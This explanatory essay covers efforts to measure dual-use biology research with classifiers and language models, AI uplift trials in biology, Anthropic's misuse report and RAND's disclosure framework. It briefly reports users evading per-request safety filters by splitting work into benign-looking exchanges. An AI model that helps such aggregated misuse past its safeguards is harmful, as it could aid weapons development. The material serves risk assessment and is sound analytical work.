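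Specialists at Illinois labeled 272 abstracts from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, by level of concern. The team turned each abstract into numbers that recorded how often each word appeared, giving more weight to words that were rare in the other abstracts. It then divided the abstracts into five parts, trained several standard classifiers on the numbers from four parts and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

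The best classifiers detected about 90 percent of the abstracts of concern. This figure is their recall, the share of relevant papers that a search finds, and it needs to be read alongside precision, the share of flagged papers that are relevant. On a poster about the same work, Caswell, Ting and colleagues described the result as "90% accuracy", but accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are correct, including those on harmless papers. The classifiers with the highest recall also raised more false alarms. Simplifying the data helped, but only brought the false alarm rate to "less than 30%" of the harmless abstracts. The team accepted this trade-off deliberately, training the software to treat a missed paper as the worse mistake.

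Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, 100 of them of concern. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a 30 percent false alarm rate catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2,970 of the others. An expert then has to read 3,060 manuscripts to find 90, so precision is about 3 percent, but the classifier still removes more than two thirds of the reading. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because software that cleared every manuscript would be 99 percent accurate and catch none of the 100.

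For this reason, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a study of how researchers test AI screening tools, objects to using accuracy as the main measure when relevant papers are rare. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 screened medical papers with 91 percent accuracy but found only 76 percent of the relevant ones.

The Illinois specialists had also supplied a list of words they associated with dual-use research. Using the whole text, one classifier flagged 83 percent of the abstracts of concern and 13 percent of the harmless ones. When the team deleted all the experts' keywords, the results barely changed, at 82 and 12 percent. When they deleted everything except the keywords, detection fell only to 78 percent, but false alarms tripled to 39 percent. So most of the useful signal was in words the experts had not listed.

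This is a warning for any monitor that begins with a keyword search. But 272 abstracts is a small collection, and the software may have picked up its quirks, such as the vocabulary of the subfields the specialists happened to sample. Ting and colleagues wanted to test larger and more varied collections and find out what had made these abstracts easy to classify.

Their slides list the keywords but not the labeled abstracts, so an outsider could try the method on other papers but could not check whether the specialists had labeled the original abstracts sensibly.

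### A count for policymakers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a much larger survey. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) wanted to show policymakers how much research they might affect by regulating gain-of-function experiments. They counted experiments that increase a pathogen's ability to cause disease and loss-of-function experiments, which reduce it, because scientists use the same techniques for both.

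The team narrowed PubMed's 37 million or so records to 159,227 candidates by subject tag, date and publication type. They then wrote 201 rules of thumb about which words suggest relevant research, used these to give papers rough labels, and trained a neural network on the labels. The network picked out about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022.

CSET's specialists checked the results by hand. From a sample of 200 papers they estimated recall at 0.80, meaning the network missed about one relevant paper in five. From another sample of 1,000 they estimated precision at 0.58, meaning about four in ten of the papers it flagged were irrelevant.

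Schuerger and colleagues describe their headline number, 7,000, both as the number of papers the network surfaced and as an estimate of how many relevant papers exist, but with these error rates the two numbers would differ. If the network surfaced 7,000 papers, about 4,060 of them (58 percent) were relevant, and since those were 80 percent of all relevant papers, the total was about 5,075. If 7,000 is already a corrected estimate, the network must have surfaced considerably more. The policy conclusions do not depend much on which is right, but anyone tracking growth from year to year would need to know.

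The team also measured how well its specialists agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark five papers out of 100 as dangerous, and three of the five are the same. They disagree on four papers. If they had each marked five at random, they would have disagreed on about 9.5 on average, so alpha is 1 − 4/9.5, or 0.58, even though they agree on 96 of the 100. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

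CSET's specialists reached agreement of 0.85 on 50 papers that all of them had labeled. However, they were judging whether an experiment had changed what a pathogen could do, which is a fairly concrete question. It is harder to agree on whether someone could misuse the result.

Loss-of-function results appeared in nearly twice as many of the survey's papers as gain-of-function results, and 29 percent of the papers contained both, so a rule against one would also affect many papers reporting the other. About 24 percent of the papers involved vaccine development. Only 2 percent involved infecting ferrets, the animals at the center of the H5N1 dispute.

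CSET published these totals and a description of its method, but not the list of 7,000 papers. Its summary page contains only findings. The only repository linked in the full report holds the questionnaire from a separate survey of scientists, and the report cites only a handful of studies as illustrations. The team gave no security reason for omitting the list, and may simply have thought that policymakers had no use for it.

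### Scoring preprints with a language model

In May 2026, Sharma, Singh and colleagues posted *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, which they describe as the first systematic analysis of dual-use research of concern on open preprint servers. They wanted to measure how much of this material appears in public titles and abstracts, and argued that preprint platforms, funders and research institutions should monitor it.

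The researchers collected 52,713 English-language preprints that bioRxiv had posted in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter based on US and international control lists kept 2,361 of them (4.5 percent). The team took the 1,000 most recent of these and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, using only its title and abstract. Twelve criteria came from a 2024 US policy that the government has since replaced. Nine of those were from the definition of dual-use research of concern, and three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to capture how much technical detail an abstract reveals. They ran the scoring three times with the criteria in different orders, averaged the results, and flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

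This flagged 232 papers. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a technical detail criterion. Thirteen papers reached it in all three groups.

The paper's abstract mentions only the 52,000 screened preprints, so readers can easily misread the scale. The language model scored 1,000 papers and flagged 23.2 percent of them. If it flagged the same share of all 2,361 papers that passed the filter, the total would be about 550, or 1 percent of the whole collection. This is only a rough estimate because the 1,000 papers were the newest, not a random sample.

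A flag is also fairly weak evidence that a paper is dangerous. Indirect signs in the abstract can be enough for a 3, even if it reports no dangerous result, and a paper is flagged if it meets any one of 17 criteria. If each criterion independently flagged 1 percent of harmless papers, 16 percent of harmless papers would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁷). The real figure would be lower because the criteria overlap, but a survey that flags papers on any one of many criteria will still tend to produce a long list. Sharma and colleagues say they do not argue that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that their authors were negligent.

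A review published the following month by Gene Godbold and colleagues produced a much shorter list. It covered 20,099 PubMed papers that used the term "gain of function", according to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a researcher at the University of Virginia. Software narrowed the papers down, people read the remaining titles and abstracts, and only 15 experimental papers met the federal criteria for dangerous work. The two surveys began with different collections and used different criteria, so their rates are not comparable. Still, counting only experiments that meet a legal definition, and having people confirm each one, will produce a far smaller number than counting any paper with a moderately worrying abstract.

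### How far to trust the scores

Sharma and colleagues had no large set of expert labels to compare their scores with, so they could not report precision or recall. Instead, they measured consistency by calculating Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs. Alpha measures only how closely the runs agree, so a model that made the same mistake in all three would score perfectly.

GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, so no criterion reached the standard for reliable conclusions. Eight of the 17 reached the tentative standard, if 0.668 is rounded to 0.67. The five criteria about technical detail matter most for judging whether an abstract would help anyone, but they included the two least consistent. Sharma and colleagues call these five preliminary and say that experts would have to calibrate them before anyone based policy on them.

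The team repeated the exercise with gpt-oss:120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. Its average score across all the criteria was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.162 for the same papers. A fixed threshold of 3 would therefore probably produce quite different lists depending on the model. However, GPT-4.1's average is hard to reconcile with a chart in the team's paper, in which nearly all of the model's scores on every criterion fall below 1, so the real gap may be smaller.

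The paper calls itself a work in progress, and there are other signs that it is one. It reports that the second model met the tentative standard on ten criteria, but the values it lists meet that standard on only five. Several criteria also have different names in the definitions and the reliability results, so it is not always clear which criterion a reliability figure describes.

Sharma and colleagues ran a useful control, scoring 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 from arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists. The averages were 0.020 and 0.001, far below those of the papers that had passed the filter. So the scores vary with subject matter. The control does not test whether they can separate worrying papers from harmless ones on the same pathogen, which is a monitor's harder job.

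The filter may also have missed many worrying papers. It rejected 50,352 papers, and even if none of the 500 sampled from them had contained anything worrying, as many as 0.6 percent of the rejected papers could have. That is about 300 papers, more than the survey flagged. The researchers acknowledge that matching words misses papers that express the same idea differently. Godbold's group found a similar problem with the search term "gain of function". It identified 62 papers in which scientists had given a microbe a new disease-causing function, and only 12 used the term in the title or abstract.

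Newer language models would probably be more consistent. GPT-4.1 was well behind the best available models by the time the survey appeared, and *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* reports accuracies of 82.1 to 96.2 percent for screening full papers. But a better model can't settle questions that experts disagree on. When three biodefense professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, judged 22 papers on viruses for Godbold's review, they agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, but split on the other seven, so any score for those seven would contradict at least one expert.

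Commercial models may also decline to process some of the papers a monitor is looking for. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of AI writing in Japanese grant summaries, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to write summaries of 49,683 projects. It declined about 200 because they concerned viruses or other subjects with possible weapons uses. Losing 0.4 percent of the projects made little difference to a study of writing style, but in a survey of dual-use research, a gap of that size could include most of the papers of interest.

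| Survey | Papers assessed | Flagged | Check against human experts | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ting and colleagues | 272 labeled abstracts | Not a count of the literature | Recall about 0.90, false alarms under 30% | Method and keywords |
| Schuerger and colleagues | 159,227 candidates | About 7,000 | Recall 0.80, precision 0.58 | Totals and an outline of the method |
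| Sharma and colleagues | 1,000 of 52,713 preprints | 232 | None on a large scale | Totals and, by their account, prompts, rubrics and annotated dataset |

### Is a scored list an information hazard?

Sharma and colleagues write that they release their prompts, scoring rubrics and annotated dataset so that others can verify and improve the work. Because the dataset gives each of 1,000 papers 17 danger scores, anyone can also sort it to find the papers rated most dangerous.

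In their impact statement, the researchers acknowledge that people could use the tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, and they promise transparent methods and shared governance in response. They do not discuss whether a ranked list could help someone looking for dangerous research. This omission is a little surprising, because they warn in the same paper that language models can summarize or adapt technical detail for people with little expertise. A list of the abstracts with the most such detail would give those people a place to start.

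*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help beginners, acknowledges in its impact statement that its findings are a potential attention hazard. It justifies publishing them on the grounds that concealment would hold back governance and safeguards. Sharma and colleagues could have made a similar argument, which would at least have shown readers that they had weighed the risk.

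The list would probably not meet the US test for classifying a compilation, which requires the compilation to reveal a relationship that the separate items do not. GPT-4.1 scored each paper from its own title and abstract, so each score is a judgment about one paper. Sorting the scores shows which papers the model rated highest, but it does not combine facts from two papers into a third fact, as the naval notices did. An official would also have to describe the damage that disclosure could cause, which is hard when the accuracy of the scores is unknown. A monitor would come closer to meeting the test if it used the model to infer what several papers implied together.

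RAND's 2004 tests, usefulness to an attacker and availability elsewhere, fit the case better. To judge usefulness, it makes sense to start from the 1,000 papers rather than all 52,713, since anybody can search a preprint server for the names of pathogens on a government list. At a minute per abstract, reading all 1,000 takes about 17 hours and reading the 232 flagged ones takes about four. If the model hasn't missed papers the reader wanted, the scores save roughly 13 hours, which is very little for an organized group planning a project over months.

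The saving is larger near the top of the ranking, where 13 papers take 13 minutes to read. But nobody has shown that the papers that met all three groups of criteria are more dangerous than the rest, and a paper can score highly just because its abstract is unusually informative.

The best argument that the list is a hazard is that it helps readers who can't judge the papers themselves. The scores help them more than the time saved does, and the model's line or two of explanation for each score would teach them something if the released dataset includes it. However, these readers couldn't tell the good flags from the bad ones. Abstracts also leave out most of the practical detail in a paper, though the full papers are a click away.

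Surveys of this kind have become routine. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an unrelated study of research on AI ethics and safety, used a language model to narrow 69,290 abstracts to 8,374. Running the detailed analysis only on those cut the cost by about 81 percent. A competent programmer could produce a list similar to the bioRxiv one without seeing the original. Withholding the list would therefore mainly keep it from people who would download a file but would not write the software to make one. That group may include some of the impulsive and less skilled people for whom small obstacles matter most.

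By RAND's standards, the list looks moderately useful at best and fairly easy to replace. No misuse of it has been documented, so the case that it is dangerous rests on reasoning alone. The argument that it is safe relies heavily on its faults. If experts corrected the scores, removed the false alarms and extended the survey to full papers, the list would become much more useful to funders and journals. It would also become harder to replace, because an outsider with a language model could copy the method but not the experts' judgment. Sharma and colleagues plan both expert calibration and full-text screening, so their decision to release this version is a poor precedent for releasing the next one.

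By the same reasoning, the 272 abstracts from Illinois, though older, may have been more sensitive per paper than the 1,000 preprints because specialists had labeled each abstract.

The list could also harm the scientists on it. The data Sharma and colleagues collected on each preprint included the authors' names and the corresponding author's institution. They write in their impact statement that they focus on published studies instead of individual scientists, but if the dataset keeps those fields, anyone can sort it by person or university. A scientist whose harmless paper received a high score would have reason to object, especially since a second model might have scored it near zero.

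### Totals, methods and lists

Totals are enough for many purposes. A legislator who wants to know whether a rule would affect 500 papers or 50,000 does not need their titles. CSET reports precision, recall and sample sizes with its totals, which gives readers a fair idea of how reliable they are. About 42 percent of the flagged papers do not belong. There is no comparable estimate for the bioRxiv survey's 232. Its makers promise far more data, which would make it possible to measure the errors, but the error rate will remain unknown until somebody does so.

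Outsiders who see only totals must trust the individual decisions behind them. If CSET's specialists had misunderstood a whole class of experiments, outsiders could not tell from the published percentages.

Releasing the method lets other researchers repeat a survey, apply it to another server or see how a different model changes the results. This is valuable when two models differ as much as GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss:120b did. But a repeat that gives a different total does not show which survey was wrong. Authors can also use the exact prompts and criteria to word an abstract so that it avoids a flag. Some people had the same worry about public criteria for preprint screening.

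Publishing a complete method also reveals most of the list, because if the preprints are public and the prompts, criteria and model are known, anyone willing to run the software can recover something close to the original scores. Withholding only the results adds a small obstacle, which may be reasonable, but it doesn't keep the list secret. CSET's approach protects its list better, because its report describes the 201 rules in general terms and gives only a few examples.

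The scored list is the best option for checking because critics can find particular mistakes and see whether they follow a pattern, and authors can contest their scores. AI developers would also need it to leave flagged papers out of a model's training data, a use that Sharma and colleagues suggest. But neither use requires a public list, since a developer or a panel of reviewers could receive it privately.

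A fairly small panel could measure most of what is missing from the bioRxiv survey. Suppose the researchers gave experts 100 of the 232 flagged papers and 100 of the 768 unflagged ones, shuffled together and without scores. If the experts considered 30 of the flagged papers and two of the others to be of concern, precision would be about 30 percent, plus or minus about 7 points. Across all 1,000 papers, that would mean about 70 papers of concern among the flagged and 15 among the unflagged, so recall would be 70 out of 85, or about 82 percent.

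The recall figure would be much less certain than the precision figure. Two papers in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent, so recall could be as low as 56 percent or as high as 97. To narrow this range, the panel would have to read several hundred more unflagged papers, plus a sample of those the keyword filter rejected. A funder that intends to rely on the results could easily afford this work, and the researchers could publish the error rates without naming any papers.

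They could also publish the list with the sensitive column removed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, did this with a database of 1,196 AI models for biology, which it built by having language models filter roughly 34,000 search results. The database is public, but Epoch AI redacted the information about each model's safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request. It still published the overall finding that only 3.2 percent of the models had any documented safeguards.

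For the preprint survey, the equivalent would be to publish the 1,000 papers without their scores. The keyword filter relied on public control lists, so this would tell readers little they could not learn from a search. Other teams could score the same papers with their own models or experts and compare the totals, but they would need the researchers' scores to check individual decisions.

Critics might reasonably worry that a team holding back its scores could quietly change them after someone found a problem. The team could prevent this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. A reviewer who later received the scores could then confirm that they were the originals. The team would have to use one fingerprint for the whole file, because if it fingerprinted each flagged paper's title separately, anyone could fingerprint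 all 52,713 public titles and look for matches.

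## Trials of whether AI helps people use dispersed biological knowledge

Nobody appears to have tested whether a scored list of papers, like the one from the bioRxiv survey, helps the people who read it. But researchers have run trials of whether AI chatbots help people with biological tasks. They call the benefit uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had.

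In most of these trials, all participants can use the internet and one group can also use AI. Both groups can reach the same public papers, videos and forums, so any difference in their results shows what the AI added by gathering and explaining public knowledge. Lewis and colleagues recommended a similar comparison for judging information hazards.

The trials may overstate how much a literature monitor's list of papers would help, because a chatbot, unlike a list, can answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong. But the researchers tell participants what to work on, so the trials don't measure help in choosing among many possible subjects, which is the main thing a danger ranking offers.

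### Questions and plans on a computer

The clearest gains were in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI. The AI users had several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

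With AI, the novices' accuracy increased by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. This is a large gain, although they still got most of the answers wrong. The researchers describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 percent.

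On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, compared with 22.2 percent for expert virologists without AI. The novices had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the scores don't show that AI made novices as capable as virologists. On most of the tests that allowed a comparison, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the models averaged 49.2 percent alone and the novices using them averaged 25.3 percent. A more skilled user might therefore have gained more. The results for six of the eight problem sets depend on only ten people.

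Amazon ran a larger trial of a frontier model before its release, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The 527 participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The 139 in biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Of these, 45 planned with the internet alone, 49 planned with the model, and 45 planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

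The model provided no material uplift in biology, but Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for "material". The gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new plans and revised ones. Even so, experts judged the instruction in 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans to be at expert level or better, so the model could sometimes teach well.

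Earlier trials with weaker models also found no significant difference. RAND's 2024 study, as Gupta and colleagues recount, compared 15 teams planning with or without models from summer 2023. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small planning trial in which participants used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model from another company. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial had few participants and one large outlier, so it cannot support a conclusion that strong. Comparing two models can show whether releasing the new one increases the risk, but it provides little evidence of what either adds to an internet search.

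### The laboratory trial

Planning an experiment is easier than carrying it out, so in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put novices in a real laboratory. The group's paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes this as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial in its field.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modeled a dual-use workflow. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no scientific instruction. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers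 switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that this result is nearly uninformative. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

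The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

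| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Models | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Internet only | Mid-2025 | Accuracy about 5% without AI, 17% with it |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people with some college biology | Internet only | A pre-release frontier model | No material uplift |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | Another AI model | Beam and Kimi K3, 2026 | No material uplift, by Reflection's account |
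| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Mid-2025 | 6.6% finished without AI, 5.2% with it |

Many people took the laboratory result as evidence that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, questioned this after reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, which began with a planning step on a computer, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, 12 of whom went on to succeed. From the notebooks, they found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21 percent to as high as 41 percent.

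The models had often given wrong advice, so poor laboratory skill was only part of the problem. The 41 percent may be too optimistic, because the people who planned correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory, and nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

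### Finding, combining and coaching

An AI system could help users by finding sources or recalling their contents from training. It could also combine facts from several sources, as Swanson did with fish oil, or coach users by explaining terms, catching mistakes and suggesting what to try next. Finding and combining are forms of aggregation, but coaching is not, since a teacher could do it with a single textbook.

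Nobody designed these trials to tell the three apart, but some results offer hints. In one of the eight problem sets in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the researchers gave every participant the key published paper at the start. This was the only set in which AI did not help. The AI group averaged 53.4 percent and the internet group 58.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search. If so, finding may explain much of the gain in the other sets. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The models also did not receive the paper, so they still had to find the literature.

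Participants' opinions suggest that AI helped more through coaching. When asked what help was most useful, 35 percent chose explaining concepts, 25 percent chose finding information and 12 percent chose spotting errors. But the researchers' analysis of the written answers suggested that correcting major errors mattered more than participants realized. AI access raised the share of answers showing such corrections by about 37 percentage points, though the confidence interval ran from 6 to 67.

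In the laboratory, the AI group asked for materials sooner but chose correctly at about the same rate as the internet group. AI seems to have helped people find information faster but not combine it better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

A trial with four groups could separate the effects of finding papers, combining them and coaching the user. The first group would use the internet alone, and the second would also get a list of relevant papers. The third would get the list and a written summary combining the papers, and the fourth would get all of this plus an interactive AI system. If the success rates on some harmless task were 10, 16, 20 and 34 percent, finding would account for 6 points of the gain, combining for 4 and coaching for 14. Aggregation, which consists of finding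 and combining, would account for 10 of the 24 points.

Researchers would need about 490 people in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 16 percent. A laboratory trial of that size would be very expensive. Active Site's trial, with 153 people, cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its researchers for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. A trial done on a computer would be much cheaper. Comparing its first two groups would show directly what a literature monitor's list adds for a reader who already has a subject in mind.

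### What the results mean for real risk

AI companies have relied heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to judge whether their models are dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own specialties. Epoch AI notes that the test's designers tried to write practical questions whose answers are not on the internet, so a high score requires more than looking things up.

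Critics doubt that such scores predict what a person could do. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. Before seeing the results of the laboratory trial, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterward, according to METR.

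Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer useful for evaluating new models. This is not reassuring, because they also found that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are thought to matter most for real risks. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built from the images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

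Others think the trials understate the danger. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) defends the claim in its title and adds that better benchmarks may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. METR warns that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more practice with a chatbot might not have helped much.

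The trials also focus on beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They are also more like the competent newcomers a literature monitor might help. Gupta and colleagues' participants came closest to this description, but many of them had probably done little laboratory work.

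In other respects the laboratory trial made the work easier than it would be for someone trying to cause harm. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. They also switched off safety classifiers that a member of the public might encounter. It's therefore hard to say whether the trial overstated or understated the real effect of the models it tested.

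Those models are now more than a year old. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reported that a 2026 model tested before release beat the previous top scores on the group's question-and-answer tests. It still considered it a critical concern that such models might help experts with sophisticated planning. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but its results cannot be reliably extended to the models of late 2026.

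Even a large uplift might not increase the risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. The upper end of the laboratory trial's pooled estimate is only 2.62. These forecasts are opinions from people whose earlier predictions were far off, although their views of the risk moved closer together after they saw the results.

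National security specialists seem more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a survey of more than 100 of them. Seventy percent thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. The figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many think the risk is already higher.

### Anthropic's five cases

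Volunteers in a trial may behave differently from people with their own projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some evidence about the second group. It describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development.

The users were working scientists, and several had links to state programs. Two of the cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests in one of these and limited the other to Anthropic's weakest models. In a third case, Claude drafted a complete grant application for sensitive research in about an hour. The remaining two involved computer-based work on potentially harmful molecules.

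Anthropic concluded that the cases showed state-linked researchers seeking Claude's help with significant dual-use work, but were not evidence of imminent biological threats. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, since the same work could lead to vaccines or treatments. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

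The cases show that professionals want this kind of help, but we can't use them to measure uplift because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also chose these cases as notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the biological cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model families. Both the computer study and the laboratory trial included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

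One of the five scientists had built a catalog of natural molecules and software for designing new ones, which is partly aggregation. The same report includes a clearer example from outside biology. A China-based user who claimed to edit defense intelligence publications had Claude help gather public information on directed-energy weapons, such as high-power microwaves. The user drew on more than a dozen open and commercial databases and produced a 23-page report for senior officials. The Pentagon worried about much the same use of public sources in the 1980s, but in this case a language model did part of the reading.

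Detecting such users is also an aggregation problem. Anthropic found that sophisticated users can make each exchange look beneficial, and that the warning signs may become clear only when investigators consider the exchanges together. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss these signs.

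## RAND's review of what its own biosecurity research may disclose

Organizations that study biological threats can also create information hazards. For example, a think tank that looks for gaps in a country's defenses may produce a list of them. In October 2025, RAND's biosecurity group, the Meselson Center, posted *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which describes the center's process for deciding which of its findings to publish.

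US rules on dual-use research were of little help to RAND because they focused on federally funded work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. The center also studies subjects such as AI in biology, where the product is usually a report. Its team searched the literature, consulted RAND experts, and tested draft questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects. The team warned that the review process would probably not be enough for laboratory research.

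### Two forms, each completed twice

The lead researcher fills in a ten-question form while writing the proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a previously unknown type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one, or amplify an existing one. A researcher who answers no can skip the detailed questions about the hazard. One who answers yes or maybe must describe the information, who might use it, what harm it could do and how severe that harm would be. The researcher also proposes ways to reduce the risk and explains how the team plans to release its results.

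Researchers also use the form to consider how the information might help people defend against the harm described, and what unrelated benefits the public would lose if RAND dropped the project or restricted the results.

The center's leaders read the form along with the proposal. If they approve the project, the researcher completes a second, 16-question form within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint. By then the team should have a better idea of what it is likely to find. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again, and reviewers compare the new answers with the old ones.

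If a hazard is unusually new, severe or hard to judge, the leaders can convene a review board of RAND staff and outside experts. The board may recommend full publication, an edited version, restricted release or, in rare cases, stopping the work.

### From scores to a decision

On the second form, researchers score four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). RAND adapted this scale from a standard for US intelligence analysts by merging its seven ranges into five. Researchers also score consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set of scores, convert the averages into "anchored" scores on a worksheet, and look up the pair in a five-by-five matrix to find which of four risk groups the project belongs to.

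| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

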